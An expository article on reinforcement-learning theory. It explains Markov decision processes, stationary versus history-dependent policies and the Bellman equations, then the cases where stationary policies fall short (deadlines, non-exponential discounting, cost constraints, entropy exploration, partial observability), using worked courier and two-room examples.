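# How reinforcement learning separates the agent from its environment

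## The two halves of a reinforcement-learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that studies how a system can learn to act well by trial and error, without being told which actions are correct. The system acts, receives a number called the reward that scores what happened, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that brings in more reward. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go and Atari games, to control robots and drones, and to adjust the behaviour of large language models.

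Reinforcement learning theory divides every problem into an agent, which selects actions, and an environment, which receives those actions and returns observations and rewards. Textbooks describe the environment as a system whose state changes at each step according to fixed probabilities. They describe the agent as a rule for selecting actions, which stays fixed while its quality is evaluated, and neither description includes the learning that produces the rule.

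### A courier with two roads

The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) use an example with three states and two actions, small enough to solve by hand. Adding a story about a courier robot makes it easier to follow. The robot waits at a depot and can take the hill road or the river road. The hill road leads to an open shop with probability 0.2 and to a locked gate with probability 0.8. The river road leads to the shop with probability 0.8 and to the gate with probability 0.2. From either place, the robot's next step takes it back to the depot. It earns 1 for returning from the shop and 0 for every other step.

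The robot and its environment interact in a loop. The robot observes that it is at the depot and takes the river road. The environment returns a reward of 0 and a new observation, the open shop. The robot acts again (at the shop, both actions send it home), and the environment returns a reward of 1 and the observation "depot", which starts the loop again.

In the usual learning problem, the robot doesn't know the 0.2 and the 0.8 in advance. In the textbook section *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, the agent starts with only a list of the possible states and a list of its actions. It has to act to find out what the actions do and where the rewards are.

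### The environment as a Markov decision process

The standard description of the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Grand-Clément builds it from five components:

- a set of states $S$ (depot, shop, gate);
- a set of actions $A$ (hill, river);
- transition probabilities $P(s,a,s')$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, so that $P(\text{depot},\text{river},\text{shop})=0.8$;
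- rewards $r(s,a,s')$ for each such move;
- a starting distribution $p_0$ over states, which here puts the robot at the depot for certain.

The "Markov" restriction is that the current state and action must be enough to fix the probabilities of what comes next, regardless of how the robot got there. In the lecture slides *Introduction to RL*, Machado recommends reading this as a restriction on the state, not on the decision process. If yesterday's rain affects whether the gate is locked today, "depot" alone is a bad state, and the modeller has to add the rain to it. If the robot cannot see everything that belongs in the state, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP.

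The robot's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, and the usual measure of that is the discounted return:

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t = r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 times as much as an immediate one. Discounting also keeps the infinite sum finite. For example, a robot that earned 1 at every step forever would have a return of 10. *Reinforcement Learning Problem* describes a discount factor of 0.9 as equivalent to a 0.1 chance, at every step, that the game ends.

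The return is a random quantity. Two robots that behave identically can have different luck at the gate.

### The agent as a policy

The other half of the problem is the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action. Policies differ in how much information they may use, and Grand-Clément groups them into nested classes, from the most general to the simplest.

| Class of policy | What the choice may depend on | Example for the courier |
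|---|---|---|
| History-dependent | Everything seen and done so far, including the current state | Switch roads after two locked gates in a row |
| Memoryless ("Markovian") | The current state and the time | Take the hill road on every tenth trip |
| Stationary | The current state only | At the depot, toss a coin |
| Stationary and deterministic | The current state only, with no randomness | At the depot, always take the river road |

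Both history-dependent and stationary policies can be either deterministic or random. The rule about locked gates, for example, is history-dependent and deterministic. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) defines policies slightly differently, following Martin Puterman's textbook on MDPs. There a policy is an infinite sequence of decision rules, one for each time step, and a stationary policy is a sequence in which every rule is the same.

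The classes differ greatly in size. With three states and two actions, there are eight stationary deterministic policies, and they produce only two distinct behaviours because the courier's choice matters only at the depot. A history-dependent policy needs an entry for every history. Counting every combination of states and actions, the courier has about 181 million histories by step ten, though most of them could never happen. Grand-Clément points out that such policies can be hard to store and use. Randomised policies can be hard to justify. A doctor, for example, may find it hard to explain why a treatment was chosen at random.

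Most of the literature works with stationary policies. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) justifies this by citing a theorem that every MDP has an optimal stationary policy.

### How good is a policy?

The value function answers this. For a policy $\pi$ and a state $s$, it is the average return the agent would get if it started in $s$ and followed $\pi$ from then on:

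$$v^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s\right]$$

Nobody has to add up infinitely many rewards to find it. For a stationary policy the value function satisfies the Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

$$v^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v^\pi(s')\right]$$

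In words, the value of where the robot is now equals the reward it can expect on the next step plus the discounted value of where that step takes it. For a courier that always takes the river road, the equation gives three lines:

$$v(\text{depot})=0.9\,[0.8\,v(\text{shop})+0.2\,v(\text{gate})]$$
$$v(\text{shop})=1+0.9\,v(\text{depot})$$
$$v(\text{gate})=0.9\,v(\text{depot})$$

The solution is about 3.79 for the depot, 4.41 for the shop and 3.41 for the gate. The depot value is 0.95 for a courier that always takes the hill road and 2.37 for one that chooses by coin toss.

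Solving the equations directly is impractical with a million states, but repeated substitution also works. This method starts with any guess, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the next guess, and repeats. Belomestny and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, which also means that the equations have only one solution. At $\gamma=0.9$, 44 rounds bring the largest error below one per cent of its starting size.

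The symbol $v^\pi$ can appear on both sides of the Bellman equation only because the robot keeps following the same policy. If it were going to switch policies after the next step, the right-hand side would need the value of the new policy. The difference can be large. In the same world, standing at the open shop is worth 4.41 to the courier that always takes the river road and 1.85 to the one that always takes the hill road. *Reinforcement Learning Problem* gives as one reason reinforcement learning is hard that the effect of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, even in a world whose dynamics never change.

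### Three meanings of "stationary"

The word "stationary" has three meanings in this literature, and they are easy to confuse.

A stationary policy is a rule that stays the same at every time step. A courier that takes the hill road on every tenth trip is not following a stationary policy. But what counts as stationary depends partly on how the modeller defines the states. Grand-Clément notes that in a problem with a fixed number of periods, the modeller can give each period its own copy of the states. A rule that depends on the period then becomes a rule that depends only on the state.

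An environment is stationary if its transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time. Ding (2026) uses the word in this sense in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton doctoral thesis, when listing the conditions an MDP must meet to have an optimal memoryless policy. If the river floods every spring and the odds on the two roads swap, the courier's environment is not stationary, even if the courier takes the river road all year. The modeller can make it stationary again by adding the season to the state.

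A stationary distribution is a property of the two halves together. Run a stationary policy in a stationary environment for long enough, and the probability of finding the agent in each state may settle down to a constant. Belomestny and colleagues give a sufficient condition: the agent can get from any state-action pair to any other, and the process has no fixed rhythm. There is then exactly one distribution $\mu^\pi$ that a further step leaves unchanged:

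$$\mu^\pi(s',a')=\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\,P(s,a,s')\,\pi(a'\mid s')$$

The courier fails the condition, because it has a rhythm. It is at the depot on every even-numbered step and away on every odd one, so the probabilities swing back and forth for ever. Its policy is stationary and its environment is stationary, and its state distribution never settles. (The long-run shares of its time do exist. A courier that always takes the river road spends half of its steps at the depot, 40 per cent at the shop and 10 per cent at the gate.)

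### Policies with adjustable numbers

A table with one row per state works for a courier but is impractical for Go, which has around $10^{170}$ board positions. For problems of that size, researchers use a parameterised policy, which is a stationary policy completely determined by a list of numbers $\theta$. The policy is usually a neural network that takes in a description of the state and outputs a probability for each action, and $\theta$ is the list of its weights.

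A single number, $\theta$, is enough to describe how the courier chooses between the roads. Let the probability of taking the river road be $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. When $\theta=0$, the courier is equally likely to take either road. A large positive $\theta$ means the courier nearly always takes the river road, and a large negative one means the courier nearly always takes the hill road.

Training then means changing $\theta$. Write $J(\theta)$ for the expected return of the policy $\pi_\theta$ from the starting state. A policy-gradient method estimates which small change in $\theta$ would raise $J$ fastest and takes a step in that direction. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, derives the formula:

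$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^k r_k\right]$$

Roughly, each action the agent took becomes more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The derivation starts from the probability of a whole episode, which is a product of policy terms and environment terms. When Ye takes the logarithm and differentiates, the environment terms drop out because they do not contain $\theta$. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient from its own experience without knowing the transition probabilities.

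In pseudocode, with $\alpha$ for the size of the step:

```
θ ← starting value
repeat for each episode:
    s ← starting state
    repeat for each step:
        draw action a from π_θ(· | s)      # θ stays constant here
        draw next state s' from P(s, a, ·)
        record s, a and the reward
        s ← s'
    g ← estimate of ∇J(θ) from the record
    θ ← θ + α g                            # θ changes here
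```

Suppose the courier starts at $\theta=0$, has the exact gradient and uses $\alpha=1$. Its depot value rises from 2.37 to 2.85 after one update and to 3.20 after two, on the way to a ceiling of 3.79. The value function is defined for a fixed policy, so each figure is the average return the courier would get if training stopped there and $\theta$ never changed again.

Some algorithms can change the policy before an episode ends. In Q-learning, the agent keeps a table of estimates of how good each action is in each state and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. It corrects one entry after every step, so its policy can change from one step to the next. Policy iteration, a method for environments whose probabilities are known, instead holds the policy fixed while it computes that policy's value function in full. It then replaces the policy with a better one and repeats the process.

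### What goes in each box

The environment has a state, and the transition probabilities describe how that state changes at every step. The agent has a fixed map from states to action probabilities, with no state of its own and no rule by which it changes. The update `θ ← θ + α g` is not part of $P$ or $\pi_\theta$. Neither is the other machinery that learning needs, such as the step size, the table of estimates in Q-learning, or the store of past transitions that deep Q-networks (Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table) use as training data.

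New textbooks and surveys still present the subject this way. Ye's diagram of a standard reinforcement-learning system has two boxes. The environment's box contains the rewards and transition probabilities. The agent's box contains the ability to read the current state and a policy for choosing an action. Learning appears there only as the goal of finding an optimal policy, without a procedure for finding it. Ye assumes that the transition probability is "completely determined by the environment and is not affected by any policy" and that the policy stays fixed while the process runs. The appendix to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) introduces the MDP with the remark that "everything in this survey is a statement about one object".

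Informal descriptions present the agent as something that learns, while the formal definitions give it a fixed policy. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook on deep reinforcement learning, calls the agent "the learner or decision-maker" and warns that training can be unstable because the data change as the policy changes. A few pages later, the definition of the value function uses a single $\pi$ with no time index. Ding likewise writes that learning consists of improving the policy, but then defines the policy as a function whose form does not depend on time.

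Belomestny and colleagues come closest to measuring the learning itself. Their introduction describes regret, the reward an agent loses over the whole run, early mistakes included, by having to learn instead of following an optimal policy from the start. But they summarize their basic setup as one in which "an agent with policy π interacts with an environment modeled as an MDP". The MDP is a standard mathematical model of the environment, while some researchers complain that there is no such model of the agent.

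## Why a stationary policy is enough in a Markov decision process

Researchers model the environment in full and the agent as a fixed rule for two reasons. The first is that the environment is given and the task is to find a policy, so they don't need to model how the agent arrives at one. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell (1962) described a system that someone observes once a day before choosing an action. The problem specifies the states, the actions, the income from each action and the probabilities of the next state, and the goal is to choose a policy that maximises total expected income. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms*, by Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and colleagues, calls computing an optimal policy for a known MDP the planning problem.

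Every MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has an optimal policy that is both stationary and deterministic. Because of this theorem, the solver doesn't need to search through policies that depend on the past, like that of the courier that switches roads after two locked gates in a row. Agarwal and colleagues credit the theorem to Richard Bellman's work of the 1950s, Blackwell credits Ronald Howard with solving the discounted problem, and later papers often cite Puterman's textbook. In *lecture 2* of a University of Washington course, Jamieson explains that the result is surprising because a rule that uses only the current state does as well as any other policy, including random and history-dependent ones.

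The theorem also guarantees a policy that Grand-Clément calls "uniformly optimal", meaning it is best from every starting state. A policy that is optimal only for a given starting distribution can choose bad actions in states the agent never reaches from that distribution.

### Proving it from the Bellman optimality equation

The Bellman equation for a fixed policy averages over the actions that the policy might take. Replacing that average with a maximum gives the Bellman optimality equation:

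$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

For the courier, only the line for the depot changes, because the depot is the only place where the choice matters:

$$V(\text{depot})=0.9\,\max\{\,0.2\,V(\text{shop})+0.8\,V(\text{gate}),\;\;0.8\,V(\text{shop})+0.2\,V(\text{gate})\,\}$$

The proof takes three steps.

The first step is to show that the equation has exactly one solution. The ordinary Bellman equation has only one because each round of repeated substitution multiplies the gap between any two guesses by at most $\gamma$. Taking the maximum can't widen that gap, because if every number on one list is within some distance of its counterpart on another, the largest numbers on the two lists are also within that distance of each other. Repeated substitution therefore converges to a single solution here too. If all values start at zero, the courier's depot value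 is 0, 0.72, 0.72 and 1.30 after the first four rounds, and it climbs towards 3.79.

Step 2 is to show that no policy, however much memory it uses, has an expected return above $V(s_0)$ from a starting state $s_0$. Suppose the agent follows a policy for $n$ steps and then stops, receiving a terminal reward of $V(s_n)$ in place of all later rewards. If it takes its last action in state $s$, the expected reward for that action plus the discounted terminal reward is at most $V(s)$, because this sum is the expression inside the maximum in the optimality equation. Stopping one step earlier with a terminal reward of $V(s)$ would therefore give an expected return at least as high. Repeating the argument back to the start shows that the expected return of the stopped run is at most $V(s_0)$. As $n$ grows, discounting shrinks both the terminal reward and the rewards it replaced towards zero, so the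 policy's actual expected return is also at most $V(s_0)$.

That second step relies on the Markov property. The probabilities for the next state depend only on $s$ and the action, so they are the same whether or not the agent remembers its past.

Step 3 is to show that some stationary policy achieves exactly $V$. Suppose a list gives one action that attains the maximum in each state. The courier's list has "river" next to the depot. An agent that always follows the list has a stationary, deterministic policy, and since its action is always the maximising one, $V$ satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation for that policy. The only solution to that equation is the policy's own value function, so the policy's value is $V$ in every state, and by Step 2 no policy has a higher value. Randomising can't help, because an average is never larger than the largest number in it.

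Agarwal and colleagues prove the theorem slightly differently. They start from the best value any policy can reach and look at what happens after the first step. Whatever the agent remembers about that step, it can then follow the same policies as if it had started in the new state. It faces the original problem again, so it has no reason to let the first step influence its choice.

The theorem also simplifies the search for an optimal policy. With 20 states and four actions, there are about 1.1 trillion stationary deterministic policies, but Szepesvári points out in the lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* that a solver doesn't have to compare them. Once it has $V$, it can find the best action in every state with a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, or about 1,600 here. Szepesvári also shows that the theorem can fail when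 the set of actions is infinite. If the actions are the positive whole numbers and action $a$ earns $1-1/a$, then every action has a better one, so no optimal policy exists, although the agent can get as close to the best value as it likes.

### A stationary copy of any policy

The optimality theorem is about the best policies. A stronger result covers all of them, including bad ones, and it uses the occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times that a policy $\pi$ visits each state-action pair:

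$$\nu^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits^\pi(s_t=s,\;a_t=a)$$

The expected return is the sum, over all pairs, of the visits multiplied by the average reward for a visit. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return. The theorem is that for any policy, however much of its history it uses, some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure. The construction is short. Divide the visits to the pair by the visits to the state:

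$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\nu^\pi(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\nu^\pi(s,a')}$$

Suppose the courier takes the hill road on its first trip and the river road on every trip after that. Starting from the depot, it makes $1+0.81+0.81^2+\cdots\approx 5.26$ discounted visits to the depot, and only the first, which has weight 1, leads to the hill road. The stationary copy takes the hill road with probability $1/5.26$, or 0.19, on every trip. Both couriers have an expected return of 3.25.

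Why does this work? Wang and Biswal (2021), in *CS292F Statistical Foundation of Reinforcement Learning*, give a proof that fits on a page. The discounted visits to any state have two sources, the chance of starting there and the chance of arriving from somewhere else:

$$\nu^\pi(s')=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}\nu^\pi(s,a)\,P(s,a,s')$$

By construction, $\nu^\pi(s,a) = \nu^\pi(s)\,\tilde\pi(a\mid s)$. Substituting this into the sum gives the equation that the copy's visits must satisfy. That equation has only one solution when $\gamma < 1$, so the original and the copy visit every state, and therefore every state-action pair, equally often.

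This gives a second way to finish the optimality proof. Szepesvári first proves the theorem by comparing only stationary policies, then observes that any other policy has a stationary counterpart with the same return from the chosen starting state. The theorem therefore still holds when all policies are compared.

The copy matches the original policy's visits and expected return, but it doesn't match everything. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) shows this with a small example. (The paper uses "Markovian" for "stationary", and Szepesvári uses "memoryless".) The example has one state and two actions, one that loops back to the state and one that ends the episode. The original policy loops $n$ times and then ends the episode, so it needs to know how many steps have passed.

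Take $n=1$ and a discount factor of 0.9. The original policy loops at step 0 and stops at step 1. It visits the state $1+0.9=1.9$ times in discounted terms, with 1 visit for the looping action and 0.9 for the ending action. The copy therefore loops with probability $1/1.9$, about 0.53, and stops with probability about 0.47. Its discounted visits to the looping action come to

$$\frac{0.526}{1-0.9\times0.526}\approx 1,$$

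as they should, and its visits to the ending action come to 0.9. But every episode under the original policy lasts exactly two steps. Under the copy, 47 per cent of episodes last one step, 25 per cent last two, and the rest last longer. Anyone who cares only about expected discounted reward can ignore the difference. Someone who has booked the robot for exactly two steps can't.

The copy also depends on the discount factor and on where the agent starts. Szepesvári stresses the dependence on the starting point. In the courier example, suppose the rule is "take the hill road if you are at the depot at step 0, and the river road at all other times". If the courier starts at the depot, the copy takes the hill road with probability 0.19. If the courier starts at the shop, it doesn't reach the depot until step 1, so the copy never takes the hill road. No single stationary policy matches the rule's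 value from both places.

A closer match is possible if the new rule can depend on the time as well as the current state. Derman and Strauch (1966), in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, proved that for any history-dependent rule and a given starting state, there is a rule of this kind that gives every state-action pair the same probability at every step. In each state at time $t$, the new rule takes each action as often as the old rule does across all the runs that are in that state at that time. The new rule still doesn't preserve the probabilities of whole trajectories, because it ignores how the agent reached its current state.

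Laroche and colleagues want the theorem partly for use with learning algorithms. It covers a policy that changes during an episode, since such a policy is just a function of the history so far. A policy that carries memory from one episode to the next is harder to cover, because its visits change from episode to episode and it has no single occupancy measure. To handle this case, they take the policies used in each of $N$ episodes and imagine an agent that picks one of them at random at the start of every episode. That agent has an occupancy measure, so one stationary policy can reproduce the average mix of data that a learner collected over all $N$ episodes, though not the improvement from the first episode to the last.

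### What the optimality theorem assumes

The proof used several conditions besides the finite sets of states and actions:

- The agent sees the state. The list in Step 3 has one entry per state, and an agent that can't tell two states apart can't look up the right entry.
- The solver knows the MDP. A stationary optimum exists in any case, but computing $V$ takes the transition probabilities and rewards, and an agent without them has to learn from its history.
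- The objective is the expected value of a sum of rewards. Step 2 swaps the rest of a run for its expected worth, which is fair only if the expected total is all that counts.
- Discounting is exponential, so the weight on a reward falls by the same factor at every step. Otherwise the worth of a state could depend on when the agent reaches it.
- The horizon is unlimited. The agent always has the same length of future ahead of it.
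- The environment does not respond to the policy. Step 2 judges every policy by the same $P$, and that would be wrong if, say, a gatekeeper could anticipate the courier's habits.

The conditions on the objective and the horizon can fail even when the agent sees everything and knows exactly how its world works.

### Deadlines

Suppose the courier has a third option at the depot, a small sorting job that gives an immediate reward of 0.3 and leaves it where it is. With an unlimited horizon and a discount factor of 0.9, the courier should ignore the job and always take the river road. If the run ends after three steps, it should still take the river road first, since the round trip yields 0.72 on average after discounting. But it then returns to the depot with one step left, too few to earn anything from another trip, so it should do the sorting job. This plan earns 0.96, compared with about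 0.83 for the best stationary policy, which chooses the job slightly more often than the river road.

Agarwal and colleagues give the general solution, which sets the value at the deadline to zero and works backwards, finding the best action for each state one step before the end, then two steps before, and so on. The resulting policy is deterministic and depends on the current state and the time, but not on the rest of the history. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this to rewards, dynamics and discount factors that all change over time, and proves that an optimal policy of the same form exists.

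Agarwal and colleagues say that modellers often add the time to the state instead, because a separate policy for each of $H$ steps takes about $H$ times as much memory.

### Other ways of discounting

Behavioural scientists often describe people as discounting hyperbolically, with a weight such as $1/(1+t)$ on a reward $t$ steps away. The weight falls quickly at first and slowly later. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym, where buying a membership gives a reward of $-1$, exercising at the next step gives $-16$, and enjoying the benefits one step later gives $30$. Going home gives $0$ and ends the episode.

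At home, before buying, the agent values the whole plan at $-1-16/2+30/3=1$, so it buys. At the gym, it discounts from the present, so exercising is worth $-16+30/2=-1$ and it prefers to go home. Its preference has changed even though it has learned nothing new and everything has happened as it expected.

Exponential discounting rules this out. The value of the plan from home would be $-1+\gamma(-16+30\gamma)$, where the bracket is the value of exercising as seen from the gym. The total can be positive only if the bracket is positive, so if the plan is worth starting, exercising is still worthwhile once the agent reaches the gym. Skalse and Abate cite proofs that no other form of discounting has this property in general.

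The paper gives three possible definitions of "optimal" for the gym-goer. A resolute agent sticks to the preferences it had at the start, so it buys the membership and exercises. A naive agent makes the plan that looks best at each step, without noticing that it won't keep to it, so it buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it wouldn't keep to the plan, so it never buys the membership. With exponential discounting, the three definitions coincide.

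In any MDP whose episodes must end within a fixed number of steps, naive and sophisticated policies can always be stationary, but resolute policies sometimes can't. Suppose the agent may start either at home or at the gym with a membership already paid for. The resolute choice at the gym is to leave if the agent started there, but to exercise if it came from home. The state is the same in both cases, so the resolute choice depends on how much time has passed.

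Economists have tended to favour the sophisticated agent. *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) follows Robert Strotz's proposal from the 1950s, which treats the problem as a game between the agent's present and future selves. The goal is a policy that none of them wants to abandon. This approach still yields a stationary policy, but the policy is an equilibrium and no longer the best the agent could do by its original standards.

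### Limits on cost

Suppose the river road wears out the courier's tyres, and its owner allows it on at most half of all trips, counted with discounting. Always taking the river road breaks this rule, while always taking the hill road is allowed but earns only 0.95. The best stationary policy is now random. It chooses the road by tossing a coin, which uses up the allowance exactly and earns 2.37.

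Memory still adds nothing here, because the reward and the wear both depend only on the occupancy measure. For any policy that keeps within the limit, there is a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure, so it keeps within the limit too. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, prove that an optimal stationary policy exists for a broad class of such problems, including ones with infinitely many states, and note that deterministic policies are not enough in general. They are enough if no single state has positive probability, either as the starting state or as the result of a transition. Roughly speaking, the agent can then use the fine detail of the state as a source of randomness.

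Discounting matters to this result. Derman and Strauch report that when the criterion is the average over an endless run, the optimal rule under linear constraints is not always stationary.

A stationary policy is not enough under a stricter kind of limit, even with discounting. The owner's rule above limits an average taken from the starting point, so a low-cost run can offset a high-cost one. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) requires the expected future cost to stay within a limit after every history that can occur. This requirement is meant for cases such as a robot entering a crowded area, where the people nearby may face a high risk even if the average risk at deployment was low.

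In the paper's example, the agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, then moves to state 3. There it can take a safe action that earns no reward or a costly one that earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 from state 1 and 1 from states 2 and 3. A stationary policy can't take the costly action at state 3 even occasionally, because that would break the limit for runs that began in state 1, so it earns 0. An agent that remembers where it started can take the costly action only after state 2, earning $\gamma/2$ on average, or 0.45 with a discount factor of 0.9. Knowing the time step wouldn't help, since the agent reaches state 3 at the same step from either starting state.

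The occupancy theorem still holds in this example, but it doesn't help. The stationary copy of the good policy takes the costly action half the time at state 3. It matches the good policy's expected visits and return, but it breaks the limit after state 1.

Gan and Mandal also prove that finding even a nearly optimal stationary policy for these problems is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in general unless P equals NP. The problem is easier when the policy can use memory, and their algorithm finds a nearly optimal history-dependent policy in polynomial time, with only small violations of the limits. The agent keeps a target instead of the full history. The target is a pair of numbers, the reward and cost the agent should still expect, and the agent updates it at each step. In the example, the target at state 3 is $(0,0)$ after state 1 and $(1,1)$ after state 2. This is all the agent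 needs to choose correctly.

### Objectives that are not expected sums

A risk-averse agent gives up some expected reward to reduce the chance of a bad outcome. It may have reason to treat the same gamble differently at step 0 and step 50, because discounting makes the later stakes smaller. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) proves that a stationary policy remains optimal if the agent's risk aversion is below a threshold that depends on the discount factor.

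Exploration gives a clearer break. Researchers sometimes train an agent without any reward, asking it only to spread its time as evenly as possible over the states, so that it has seen everything before a real task arrives. They measure evenness by entropy, which is highest when the agent spends equal time everywhere. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, noticed that the usual objective averages over infinitely many trials before it measures evenness. Writing $d$ for the share of time spent in each state during one trial and $H$ for entropy, the two possible objectives are

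$$H(\mathbb{E}[d])\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}[H(d)].$$

The first depends only on average visits, so memory is pointless. The second asks for even coverage within each trial.

They illustrate the difference with an agent standing between two rooms, with just enough time to explore both. A policy that looks only at the current position tosses a coin in the middle, explores one room, comes back and tosses again. In half of its trials it explores the same room twice. Counting each room as one state, the average over many trials is perfectly even and scores 1 bit on the first objective. On the second it scores only 0.5, because half the trials score 1 and half score 0. An agent that remembers which room it has already seen scores 1 every time. (In a building this predictable, a clock would do just as well: go left at the start and right at half-time. Where chance affects when the agent gets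 back to the middle, the clock isn't enough.)

Mutti and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy with memory is always optimal for the single-trial objective. A policy that uses only the state and the time does strictly worse whenever the best policy of that kind is randomised. Their proof still uses the optimality theorem, but applies it to a larger MDP in which each state is an entire history of the original and the agent receives its entropy score as a reward at the end. The best policy in the larger MDP depends only on the current state, which is the whole history in the original MDP.

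Keeping track of the full history makes the problem much larger. A world with three states has 59,049 possible sequences of ten states, and the number triples with each further step. Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the optimal policy is NP-hard, so no encoding will avoid the difficulty in every case unless P equals NP. They suggest more compact forms of memory, such as a window on recent states or a recurrent neural network. The amount of memory needed varies from one world to another. In a three-state version of the two rooms, remembering the last two states gives perfect exploration. In River Swim, a standard test problem in which the far end of a short chain of states is hard to reach, any window shorter than the whole episode makes exploration worse.

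## When the agent cannot see the whole state

The optimality theorem gives the agent a list of the best action for each state. To use the list, the agent must know which state it is in. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describes two reasons why it might not. Several states can give the same sensor reading, as when a robot in a corridor stands at one of three identical doors. Sensor readings can also be wrong, as when face-recognition software identifies the wrong person.

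A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds two components to an MDP:

- a set of observations that the agent can receive;
- observation probabilities $O(s',a,o)$, the chance of receiving observation $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

The states, transition probabilities and rewards work as before, but the agent receives an observation $o$ instead of the next state $s'$. If a sensor gives the right reading 80 per cent of the time in each of two states, the observation probability $O$ is 0.8 for the right reading and 0.2 for the wrong one. If both states always give the same reading, the agent can't use the sensor to tell them apart.

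The simplest response is to treat the observation as if it were the state. The agent then behaves the same way in all states that look alike, which can greatly reduce the reward it receives.

### Two identical rooms

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, showed this with an example that has two states, two actions and only one observation. It is easy to picture as two identical rooms side by side. The agent can walk left or right. It earns 1 when it walks through to the other room and $-1$ when it walks into a wall and stays where it is. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return depends on how it chooses:

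| What the agent does | Return |
|---|---|
| Sees which room it is in and always walks through | 10 |
| Always walks the same way | $-8$ at best |
| Tosses a fair coin at every step | 0 on average |
| Alternates between left and right | 8 at worst |

An agent that always walks right earns 1 on its first step if it starts in the left room, but then it walks into the same wall forever, so its return is $1-0.9\times10=-8$. If an agent that alternates hits a wall on its first step, it stays in the same room and its next step goes the other way. It never hits a wall again, so its return is $-1+0.9\times10=8$. If its first step doesn't hit a wall, its return is 10.

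The proof that randomising can't help in an MDP compares the actions available in a single state. It doesn't apply here, because the agent can't tell the two rooms apart and has to choose the same way in both. If it always makes the same choice, it never leaves the room where that choice is wrong.

Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can reduce the return by an arbitrarily large amount. This is less dramatic than it sounds, since they increase the loss by scaling up all the rewards, which also raises the optimum. The return of $-8$ is more worrying, because possible returns run from $-10$ to 10, so an agent that lacks one bit of information can fall from the top of the range almost to the bottom.

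To alternate, the agent needs either a memory of its last action or a clock. Many authors call a policy memoryless even if it uses the time, but Singh and colleagues count a clock as memory and exclude policies that use one from their search.

A stochastic policy can also outperform the best deterministic one in larger problems. Williams and Singh (1998), in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, trained an agent to assign jobs of three types to three servers, each of which was fastest at one type. The agent saw the type of the waiting job but not the length of the queues. The best deterministic policy sent each job to the server that was fastest at it and placed 87 per cent of jobs. Half of all jobs were of one type, so their server kept filling up. The learned stochastic policy sent about a quarter of those jobs to the server whose type was rarest and placed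 95 per cent of all jobs.

In a small grid world where many squares looked alike, the best deterministic policy earned a reward of 0.024 per step and the learned random policy earned 0.047. An earlier algorithm that used memory had earned 0.12.

### No policy is best from everywhere

An MDP has a policy that is best from every starting state, but no stationary policy is best from both rooms in the two-room example. If the agent starts in the left room, the best stationary policy chooses "right" about 53 per cent of the time and earns 0.03. The same policy earns $-0.08$ from the right room, where the best stationary policy favours "left" by the same amount. If both starts are equally likely, the best stationary policy chooses each action half the time.

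Singh and colleagues prove that some POMDPs have no stationary policy that is best for every hidden state, or even for every observation. Changing the policy changes both the value of each hidden state and how often the agent is in each of the states that share an observation. A change that raises the value of one observation can therefore lower the value of another.

Someone then has to decide which starting points count. *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, by Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, avoids this choice by scoring policies on their average reward per step. That average doesn't depend on where the agent starts, as long as the agent can always get from any state to any other.

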